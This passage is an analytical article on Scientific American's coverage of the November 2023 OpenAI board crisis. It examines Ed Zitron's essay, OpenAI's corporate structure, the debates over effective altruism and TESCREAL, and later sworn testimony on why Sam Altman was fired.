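# Scientific American on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

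## The firing of Sam Altman and what Scientific American published about it

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a largely new board. The main piece on the crisis in the popular-science magazine Scientific American is *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion essay by Ed Zitron, who runs a public-relations agency and writes a newsletter about the technology industry. Zitron argues that money defeated a nonprofit safeguard. No staff news story, podcast episode or reprint about the crisis in the magazine has surfaced, though one may exist.

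### The essay and its author

The essay's date has to be inferred from its contents. Zitron mentions Microsoft's "nonvoting observer seat" on the OpenAI board, which OpenAI announced on Wednesday 29 November 2023 (Fortune, 2023), so the essay appeared no earlier than that day. Zitron also writes that OpenAI is "on pace" to take in more than $1 billion in 2023, so the year was probably not over. The essay places Microsoft's $10 billion investment "last year", which would mean Zitron was writing in 2024, but this looks like a slip. The same essay dates the investment to January, and the Los Angeles Times' *Five days of chaos*, written in the week of the firing, also puts it earlier in 2023. The essay most likely appeared in the last two days of November or in December 2023.

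Scientific American labels Zitron's essay "opinion and analysis" and notes at the end that the author's views are "not necessarily those of Scientific American". This distinguishes it from an editorial, which gives the publication's own position. It also differs from a news report, whose writer gathers accounts from witnesses and documents and compares them where they conflict. Zitron quotes no interviews of his own and no internal papers. He relies on other journalists' reporting for the events, including a Reuters theory about Q*, an OpenAI system said to do grade-school mathematics, and adds that later reports disputed the theory. He also admits that "we don't actually know why Altman was fired". The essay is therefore first-hand evidence of how one critic interpreted the crisis within weeks and of what the magazine thought worth printing, but second-hand evidence of what happened inside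 OpenAI.

The author note in Scientific American describes Zitron as chief executive of EZPR, a technology and business public-relations agency, author of the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and host of the podcast 15 Minutes in Hell. Born in London, he started out as a video-games journalist before moving into public relations, and he began the newsletter in 2020. He made his name as a critic with a 2023 issue called "The Rot Economy", which argues that technology firms now pursue growth above everything else, to the detriment of innovation and customers. The phrase "Rot Economy" appears three times in the OpenAI essay. Zitron developed this theory before the OpenAI crisis, so his account of the crisis is likely to fit it. He has since become one of the best-known sceptics of the AI boom, and broadcasters including CNBC and the BBC interviewed him about it in 2026.

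Zitron had written for the magazine once before. In *AI Is Becoming a Band-Aid over Bad, Broken Tech Industry Design Choices*, he complained about cluttered phones and software and accused companies of using AI to sell basic usability back to their customers. The article cannot be coverage of the crisis, because the web developer Bjarnason (2023) linked to it on 17 October 2023, a month before the firing.

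### From dismissal to return

The board acted around midday in California on Friday 17 November. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, the directors wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in its duties. They gave no example, and fuller reasons came out only later, in press reports and sworn testimony. (Zitron puts the words "consistent candor" in quotation marks. The board did not use that exact phrase, though the sense is the same.)

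Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive at once, and the directors wrote that they expected a "seamless transition". They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman of the board but meant to keep him as OpenAI's president. Brockman resigned within hours. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, quoted him as saying he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". Three senior researchers left with him.

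By Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who had been pressing for Altman's reinstatement, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. During his two days in the job, Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

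Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday 20 November OpenAI's employees published a letter calling on the board to resign and reinstate Altman. They said they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs, if the board refused. Popular Science's *OpenAI chaos explained* (2023) reported more than 500 signatures that morning, and the total eventually reached 745 of about 770 employees, or 97 per cent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed too, having voted as a director to remove Altman three days earlier, a decision he now publicly regretted. Zitron writes of "hundreds" of employees, which is accurate but doesn't show that nearly all of them signed.

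The two sides reached a deal on the evening of Tuesday 21 November. A few hours later, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported that the new directors included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Taylor became chairman. Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, kept his seat, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. These terms make the outcome a little less one-sided than it appears in Scientific American, where Zitron writes that OpenAI had to "oust its entire board" one paragraph after noting that D'Angelo stayed.

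OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November. Murati returned to her post as chief technology officer and Brockman to his as president. OpenAI also announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

### Who owned OpenAI and who controlled it

OpenAI's board held no shares in the business, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. It could still dismiss Altman without asking the investors because of how OpenAI's founders and lawyers had structured the organisation.

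OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money. By November 2023 there were four main legal entities:

- **OpenAI, Inc.**, the nonprofit, is a tax-exempt charity and so has no shareholders. Its board of directors stood at the top of the whole structure.
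- **OpenAI GP LLC** was a management company. The nonprofit owned all of it and used it to control the business.
- **A holding company** pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and outside investors other than Microsoft.
- **OpenAI Global, LLC**, the capped-profit company, was the business itself. The holding company owned the majority of it and Microsoft a minority, which Crouse (2023), in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*, put at 49 per cent.

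The entity names come from TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, which describes the structure as of September 2025. Parr's *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*, an opinion article published after Altman's return, suggests that the structure was the same during the crisis. Legal writers sometimes use other names for the lower layers. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, call the investors' vehicle OpenAI LP and the company beneath it OpenAI LLC. They also say that everyone who invested through the partnership signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership in line with the nonprofit's charitable purposes.

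The nonprofit, the staff, the investors and Microsoft therefore shared ownership of the business, but the nonprofit's board controlled it through the management company, and investors had no vote at any level. Investors bought a claim on profits, up to a limit. OpenAI explained when it introduced the design in 2019 that each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance and that anything above it went to the nonprofit. With a hypothetical cap of ten times the investment, someone who put in $1 million could never receive more than $10 million, however valuable OpenAI became.

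The 2019 rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Popular Science overstated the restriction when it wrote that OpenAI barred every director from having a financial interest.

Zitron's summary of all this in Scientific American is that the nonprofit "fully owns" the for-profit entity in which Microsoft invested. That is wrong about ownership, as Microsoft's large stake shows. It would have been right about control, and control is what his argument needs, so the mistake does limited damage. It does blur the odd feature of the design, which was that people who had paid for much of the business had no formal say in who ran it. (The structure has changed since. OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the conversion of the business into a public benefit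 corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose beside profit, to October 2025.)

Dismissing Altman took a simple majority of the board. Under bylaws from 2016, most of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning. The board had six members in November 2023, so a majority was four, and exactly four acted. Three other directors had resigned before the crisis, and on the earlier board of nine the same four people would have been one vote short. The directors also did not have to consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which learned of the decision shortly before the public did. According to Popular Science, Nadella was reportedly "blindsided".

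### The six directors and effective altruism

Of the six board members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent, meaning they neither worked for OpenAI nor held equity in it. They were D'Angelo, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur whom Zitron describes as a robotics engineer. Sutskever joined the three independent members to form the majority.

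Toner and McCauley are the two directors with links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI, and other parts work on causes such as global poverty and animal welfare. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) discusses Toner's standing in the movement. The Daily Beast reported that she took over her board seat from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky had joined the board after a $30 million gift to OpenAI. The source for McCauley's link is Scientific American, where Zitron calls her "one of the board members" with "deep ties" to the movement. He does not name the others, and he introduces Toner only as an AI safety researcher.

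The Daily Beast described Sutskever as a long-standing believer that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but many people believe that without being effective altruists, and the article does not show that he was one. That leaves only two of the four votes to remove Altman with a link to the movement, which would not have been enough to remove him.

Zitron describes effective altruism as a movement that "fears an AGI could destroy humanity", which fits the part of it that works on AI but leaves out the rest. He contrasts this movement with effective accelerationism, whose name is a play on effective altruism. Its supporters believe people should develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. Zitron calls them "fervent acolytes of the Rot Economy", a description few of them would accept, and considers them the winners of the crisis.

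## What the magazine's essays argued about money, safety and effective altruism

### Zitron's argument

In Scientific American, Zitron calls OpenAI's nonprofit a "firewall", meaning that its board should have kept the business working towards AGI for everyone's benefit when investors wanted faster growth. The board used its main power when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, but it could not keep him out. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and Nadella demanded changes to the nonprofit's governance. Investors such as Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, also disliked the dismissal. Altman returned alongside directors whom Zitron considers businesspeople first, and Microsoft gained its observer seat. Zitron concludes that OpenAI is still a nonprofit in name, but that its board is now subordinate to Altman, and Altman is subordinate to the financiers who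 reinstated him.

On paper the firewall was fairly strong. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that every investor and employee signed an agreement to put its charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the business's operating agreement, which puts the duty to the mission before "any obligation to generate a profit". But someone had to enforce these promises, and an employee who had signed one could still resign. Zitron doesn't discuss the agreements, but they support his argument, because the staff and Microsoft defeated the board, apparently without breaking any of them.

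Zitron calls what lay outside the firewall the "Rot Economy". *The Rot Economy* complains that investors judge companies by growth alone, meaning more revenue, a higher valuation and a larger market share, even if the product gets worse. Meta's shares rose by double digits after it dismissed 11,000 people, although it had lost $13.7 billion on its virtual-reality "metaverse" and Facebook was gaining active users more slowly. Google's search results filled up with pages written to please its ranking system. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies hoping to sell their stakes at a profit, gave Adam Neumann money for a new property business after the valuation of WeWork, his office-rental company, had fallen from a nominal $47 billion to $2.9 billion.

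OpenAI is an unusual case for this theory. It had capped investors' returns and given them no vote, so its directors had less reason to chase growth than the directors of Meta or Google. That makes the crisis a good test of Zitron's argument, because if even OpenAI put growth first, few companies could resist doing so. Other parts of the theory fit OpenAI less well. Zitron gives no example of an OpenAI product that got worse, and in the newsletter he had even described Microsoft's Bing search engine, paired with ChatGPT, as winning headlines for the service people wished Google would provide. He also writes that the new OpenAI wants growth in revenue, users and "capabilities" with "no concern for whether its products are actually improving". This is puzzling, since a more capable model is a better product in at least one obvious sense.

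### Reporting, inference and prediction

Zitron relies on other journalists for facts including the staff revolt, the new directors, the observer seat and Altman's attempt to raise money from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip company. From these facts he infers a "conspiracy of extremely rich people" against the nonprofit. But he shows only that rich people objected, not that they coordinated, and Khosla is the only private investor he names. He also omits that OpenAI listed Khosla Ventures among its investors in 2019, which would have helped his argument by showing that Khosla had money at stake.

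Several of Zitron's strongest claims are predictions. He writes that Nadella "will now have direct influence on everything that OpenAI does" and that the financiers "can (and will) control" Altman's destiny. He states other predictions in the present tense, as if they were already true. For example, he writes that venture capitalists and Microsoft control OpenAI, although the nonprofit's board still had legal control and Microsoft's observer could not vote.

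Zitron does have a better argument for Microsoft's influence, which he mentions almost in passing. He says OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion, because Microsoft was paying in instalments and mostly in credits for its own cloud computing. A company that trains large models needs computing power, so a supplier that can slow its delivery has influence even without a board seat. OpenAI gave the need to spend billions on cloud computing as a main reason for setting up its capped-profit company in 2019. If Zitron is right about Microsoft's leverage, then, the events of November 2023 mainly revealed leverage that already existed.

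Microsoft also had less to lose than the board did. Its shares fell 1.7 per cent on the day of the firing and rose 2.1 per cent to a record the following Monday, after it announced that it was hiring Altman, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps*. Shareholders apparently thought that Microsoft would do well even if OpenAI's staff joined it. The directors had no comparable alternative, because a nonprofit meant to build safe AGI would have had little left to govern without staff.

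Zitron's error about ownership doesn't affect his conclusion, and he may have been thinking of the management company, which the nonprofit did wholly own, as TechRepublic notes. His claim that OpenAI had to "oust its entire board" weakens his argument more. Five of the six directors left, including Altman and Brockman. Zitron says the new board replaced "technological idealists" with "Rot Economy capitalists", but he has also written that Altman shares the Valley's growth-at-all-costs mindset, so at most three of the departing directors were idealists. He lists D'Angelo as one of the capitalists, although D'Angelo sat on the old board and voted to dismiss Altman. (OpenAI still lists D'Angelo as a director.) A capitalist siding with the idealists doesn't fit Zitron's account, in which one group simply replaced the other.

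### Whether the argument needs a motive

Zitron admits that nobody knows why the board fired Altman, but in the same sentence he attributes the firing to a conflict between OpenAI's commercial side and its nonprofit. Elsewhere he calls the firing one of the nonprofit's "personnel decisions". He offers no evidence for the conflict, and the board had mentioned only Altman's lack of candour in its announcement.

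His argument about governance holds whether the directors acted over safety or over a personal quarrel. It rests on the fact that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, used it, and gave way within days to people who had no vote. The board's power is a weak safeguard if it works only when the staff and the largest investor agree with how it is used.

The motive matters much more for the claim in Zitron's headline, that the collapse "bodes ill for AI benefiting humanity". If the directors were defending the mission, financial interests prevailed over it. If they had some other reason and handled the dismissal badly, the lesson might be only that a board cannot impose a drastic decision on its staff while refusing to explain it. Zitron grants that the execution was "messy" but doesn't consider that this may have decided the outcome. Even Shear, whom the board had appointed, threatened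 to resign unless he saw evidence against Altman.

The staff are the hardest part of the story to explain as a conspiracy of the very rich. Nearly all of them signed the letter, yet Zitron gives them only half a sentence. They did have money at stake, because OpenAI had designed its 2019 structure partly to offer employees "startup-like equity", and Zitron mentions a rumoured valuation of $80 billion. Greed could explain the letter, but loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence could explain it equally well, and the essay gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

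### How little Zitron says about safety

Zitron writes little about whether AI is safe, given the essay's headline. He mentions the "risk of extinction" once, in the first paragraph, as a fear that arrived with the AI boom. He doesn't describe Toner's work on the subject. He also doesn't discuss what the old board had done to make OpenAI's models safer, or what it might have done had it won, which a reader would need to know to judge how much humanity lost. He comes closest to naming a specific danger when he warns that OpenAI will sell products into "critical infrastructure like the life sciences" without caring whether they improve.

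Zitron also doesn't propose a remedy. He calls the affair a "cautionary tale" and ends with a jibe at Silicon Valley's conformity. He doesn't mention the conclusions one might draw if money can overwhelm a nonprofit board, such as that governments should regulate AI companies, that boards need independent funding, or that the structure was hopeless from the start.

Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023), published on 21 November before the two sides had reached their deal, complained that a small circle of people still governs AI. That complaint applies to the old board as much as to the new one, since four people had tried to settle the leadership of a company whose decisions might affect everyone. Zitron regrets the old board's defeat but doesn't ask who had chosen its members or to whom they answered. In the same weeks, Tech Policy Press interviewed the journalist Karen Hao about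 what policymakers should learn from the crisis. The introduction also suggested, as one might have expected Zitron to do given his work in public relations, that the drama could serve as marketing for OpenAI, because rumours of a dangerous breakthrough make the company's products seem powerful.

Nicola Jones's news report in the science journal Nature, *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress — and safety* (2023), relies on interviews with named researchers, so readers can weigh each opinion by who is speaking and what they know. Zitron's essay gives only his own view, as a critic of the technology business with no stated expertise in AI safety. Jones's method is clearly better for assessing the consequences for safety. It has less of an advantage in explaining the firing, because researchers outside OpenAI had no more access to the board's deliberations than Zitron did.

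### Idealists and accelerationists

Zitron mentions effective altruism in only one clause and treats the departing directors as well-meaning people defeated by money. He calls the outcome a "resounding victory" for effective accelerationists (e/accs). The Free Press reached much the same conclusion, writing that "the e/accs are in control." Part of its evidence was an unnamed source who said that almost all of OpenAI's employees had an accelerationist outlook. One person's word is weak evidence for the philosophy of more than 700 people.

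Altman is an awkward champion of accelerationism. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both camps, points out that Altman had called for governments to regulate AGI projects. Most accelerationists are libertarians who oppose such regulation, and Torres concludes that Altman still had "one foot in the AI safety camp". Zitron's opposing evidence, Altman's fundraising for chips, shows that he wanted to build a great deal of AI quickly, but a person can want both that and regulation. The accelerationists got a result they liked, but that is not the same as taking over the company.

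Zitron's gentle treatment of effective altruism is a little surprising. He thinks the pursuit of growth explains most of what the technology industry does, so one would expect him to distrust any philosophy popular there. Molly White shows that distrust in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which describes both movements as a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses. White also begins with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and at one time probably the best-known effective altruist. According to Torres, some effective altruists feared that the OpenAI affair would damage their reputation as badly as FTX had. Zitron, who attacks cryptocurrency at length in *The Rot Economy*, mentions neither Bankman-Fried nor FTX here.

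### Charles Stross and TESCREAL

In December 2023 the magazine printed another opinion essay that touches on effective altruism, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction … Real*. Its author, the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross, thinks far worse of the movement. The essay is about rich men who treat the novels of their youth as plans, and it does not mention OpenAI, Altman or the board. Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos favours giant orbital habitats, and Mark Zuckerberg has spent $10 billion on a metaverse, an idea from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

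Stross objects that this fiction contained political views its readers didn't notice. Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine Amazing Stories in 1926, promoted stories that combined capitalist success with faith in technical fixes and enthusiasm for frontier colonialism. John W. Campbell, who edited the rival Astounding from 1937 to 1971, was in Stross's words "racist, sexist and a red-baiter". Later authors recycled what they had read because they were trying to entertain readers and earn a living. Stross compares the genre to a language model trained on the output of earlier models.

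For the resulting ideology he borrows the label TESCREAL from Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team. The letters stand for seven outlooks:

- **Transhumanism** favours using technology to enhance human beings.
- **Extropianism** looks forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
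- **Cosmism** is close to extropianism and has roots in Russian mystical thought.
- **Rationalism** here means a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning.
- **Effective altruism** is the movement to which Toner and McCauley had links.
- **Longtermism** holds that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

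Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that people in the AGI movement use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. Zitron had called benefiting humanity "a noble goal". Stross agrees with Gebru and Torres, and describes TESCREAL as a kind of secular religion that gives billionaires an appealing excuse for enriching themselves.

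Stross had probably written most of this before the board dismissed Altman. The blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), dated 10 November, describes a talk on the same theme that he had given that week in Stuttgart. The next day the software developer Simon Willison quoted the talk's line about people who "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (Willison (2023)), an image that Stross uses again in the magazine. If the essay grew out of the talk, that would explain why it doesn't mention OpenAI. The talk did discuss AI safety. Stross said the alarm at the British government's AI Safety Summit, held shortly before at Bletchley Park, seemed to come from science-fiction stories, and he called it "bullshit". The Scientific American essay doesn't mention the summit.

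Stross is careless about effective altruism in particular. He writes that it and longtermism "discount relieving present-day suffering to fund a better tomorrow centuries hence". That is at least arguable for longtermism, but effective altruism began around 2009 focused entirely on global poverty, and many of its members still take little interest in AGI. Torres makes both points in the Truthdig article on accelerationism, so one of the two people who coined the label contradicts Stross's use of it.

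Unlike Stross, Torres also applied the label to the OpenAI crisis. Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet across, effective altruism and accelerationism would lie about an inch apart, because supporters of both want a vast spacefaring civilisation full of artificial minds. The field of AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, would be three feet away. On this view, the fight over Altman was a "family dispute". Torres had already argued in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that these ideologies are a central reason companies like OpenAI pursue AGI.

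If Torres is right, Zitron's distinction between idealists and accelerationists matters much less than he thinks. But a shared ideology can't explain why the two sides fought or why Altman's side won. Zitron's account is much more useful for explaining that, which requires looking at what divided them, such as their estimates of the danger from AGI, and at who had the money and the staff.

### The reply in Asterisk

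Ozy Brennan responded to the “TESCREAL” label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan names Scientific American among the publications that have carried endorsements of the concept and allows that it has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delay itself causes deaths. But they share assumptions that most outsiders would find strange, such as the idea that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very alike to a medieval peasant.

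Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven outlooks. The objection applies directly to the OpenAI board, because Toner's links to effective altruism do not show whether she wanted to settle space.

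Brennan also denies that these movements sacrifice the living to the unborn. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that mainly affect the future. Anyone who wants action on climate change already accepts some burden today for the sake of people who don't yet exist. Brennan thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. Someone who believes that AI might cause extinction within 30 years will prioritize it with or without a special theory about future generations. This seems right about AI risk but less convincing about longtermist philosophers, some of whom argue that the loss of trillions of possible lives would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

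The last part of the reply is weaker. Brennan attacks Torres for wanting to end economic growth and technological innovation, and describes the premature babies and disabled people who would die as a result, but the label could be accurate even if Torres is wrong about all of this. The label has remained in use. Torres's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025) attributes to Musk, Peter Thiel and others a worldview in which digital beings replace humanity. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the label to argue that the AI safety movement's idea of humanity excludes Black and other marginalised people.

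Stross doesn't call for an end to growth, so that part of Brennan's reply doesn't apply to him. Brennan's points about effective altruism do count against Stross's one sentence on how the movement spends its money. But they don't address his main argument, that novelists writing for a living are a poor source of plans for the future. Brennan partly agrees with that argument, remarking that the discussion should include more people "who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

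## Why the board fired Altman, from press reports and sworn testimony

Three of the four board members who voted to dismiss Altman have since said, in interviews or under oath, that they had stopped believing what he told them. The dispute they describe was mainly about whether the board could supervise him. Zitron attributed the dismissal to a clash between OpenAI's commercial side and its nonprofit, though he was guessing, like most people who wrote about it in November 2023. He was partly right, since some of what the board members say Altman hid or misstated concerned safety procedures and the launch of a commercial product.

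### What the press reported in November 2023

A popular explanation was that the board wanted to develop AI more cautiously than Altman did. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cites a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, of disagreements about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development. Columbia Journalism Review collected similar reports, several of which concerned a paper by Toner. Altman reportedly complained that the paper was too critical of OpenAI and too favourable to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and then tried to remove her from the board.

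The New York Times gave a less philosophical explanation, reporting that the directors had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should fill the board's empty seats. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, called this the first report to offer "a glimmer of an explanation".

Other writers blamed effective altruism. In *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published three days after the firing, Roberts (2023) compared OpenAI with FTX and noted that at least two directors had ties to the movement. He quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, on an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" (a "decel" is someone who wants to slow technology down), though Armstrong had begun the sentence with "if". Roberts admitted it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed, and he had no evidence of what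 the directors had said to each other.

Reuters reported the Q* theory that Zitron mentions. In the version carried by The Jerusalem Post, two unnamed people said that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and its sources called it one factor in a longer list of grievances. The Verge then cited one unnamed person who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that this was one source against two, but the count doesn't help much when all three are anonymous. Toner, who as a director should have known of any letter, has since denied that a technological advance frightened the board. OpenAI did have a project called Q*, so the rumour was probably wrong only about the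 project's role in the firing.

In a post that Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced in full, Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job, and that it did not remove Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Shear had publicly favoured slowing down work on advanced AI, so he had no ideological reason to hide a dispute about safety, but he was trying to reassure staff and customers, which gave him a practical reason to play one down. In the next sentence of his post, he promised that the board supported selling OpenAI's models.

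Shear also knew only what the directors had told him that day. In the forum thread *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*, a commenter quoted a press report that he had been unable to get "written documentation of the board's detailed reasoning". The word "specific" also does not rule out a general loss of trust that included safety matters, which is roughly what the directors later described. Toner hinted at this on 29 November, when she wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

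### What Toner and McCauley saw

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her best-known example, that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. In the interview extract posted as *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she added that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

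Toner is a good witness on all of this because, as a director, she knew what Altman told her, but she is less well placed to say why he did it. She said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, and that the four directors concluded they could not believe him only after years of such incidents.

Toner also said that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they couldn't trust Altman and showed it screenshots of what they considered lying and manipulation, Gizmodo reported. The executives were probably Sutskever and Murati. The quarrel over Toner's paper broke out the same month. She said Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. If so, the quarrel added to their distrust but did not start it.

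Toner repeated much of this under oath in 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. In video testimony, she said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She also said she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another director when ChatGPT came out, recalled a stronger reaction, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she may not be neutral, but she and Toner agree that Altman released the product without properly informing the board.

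The jury also saw parts of McCauley's video deposition. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she said the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives, and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) quotes her most damaging phrase in its headline. But McCauley did not work at OpenAI and learned about its culture largely from people who did.

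*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman, speaking to another director, misrepresented her view on removing Toner. McCauley knew her own view firsthand, but only the other director could say what Altman had told him. Altman did have some support for removing Toner, since Sutskever told lawyers that he had discussed it with Altman and had at one point been in favour.

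### What Murati and Sutskever saw

Murati worked with Altman every day, so her account of his conduct inside the company is first-hand. In recorded testimony reported by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said her concern was that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said he had at times deceived her, undermined her as technology chief and set executives against each other. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they fired him, because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Murati now runs her own AI company, which gives her an interest in how people see OpenAI, but her testimony isn't flattering to either side.

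Much of what she had seen reached the board through Sutskever. A forum user posted part of his October 2025 deposition as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. In it, Sutskever says that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots after he had discussed his worries with them. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent it only to the three independent directors because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He also wrote a memo about Brockman.

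OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked Sutskever for the source of each claim in the memo, and he nearly always named Murati. For example, he had written that the start-up incubator Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Asked why he hadn't spoken to the other people named in the memo, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him.

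This matters most for the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI announced shortly before the firing. Musk's side contended that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about sending the model to the safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. But Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon, and he admitted in the deposition that he didn't know whether the review had taken place. Murati knew what Altman had told her, so the evidence that he misled her is better than the evidence that he skipped a review. Sutskever now says that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation", and that the board was inexperienced and rushed the process.

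Sutskever confirmed the memo in his trial testimony on 11 May 2026. He said he had signed the staff letter to stop OpenAI from being destroyed, so his change of sides was not a retraction. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, but in the deposition he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year without planning it. He said it wasn't feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A year of gathering evidence would make the case against Altman sound much more thorough than screenshots collected on request.

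Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but he still had a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He also couldn't remember several important conversations, including what D'Angelo had said when asking for the memo.

### The dossier in The New Yorker

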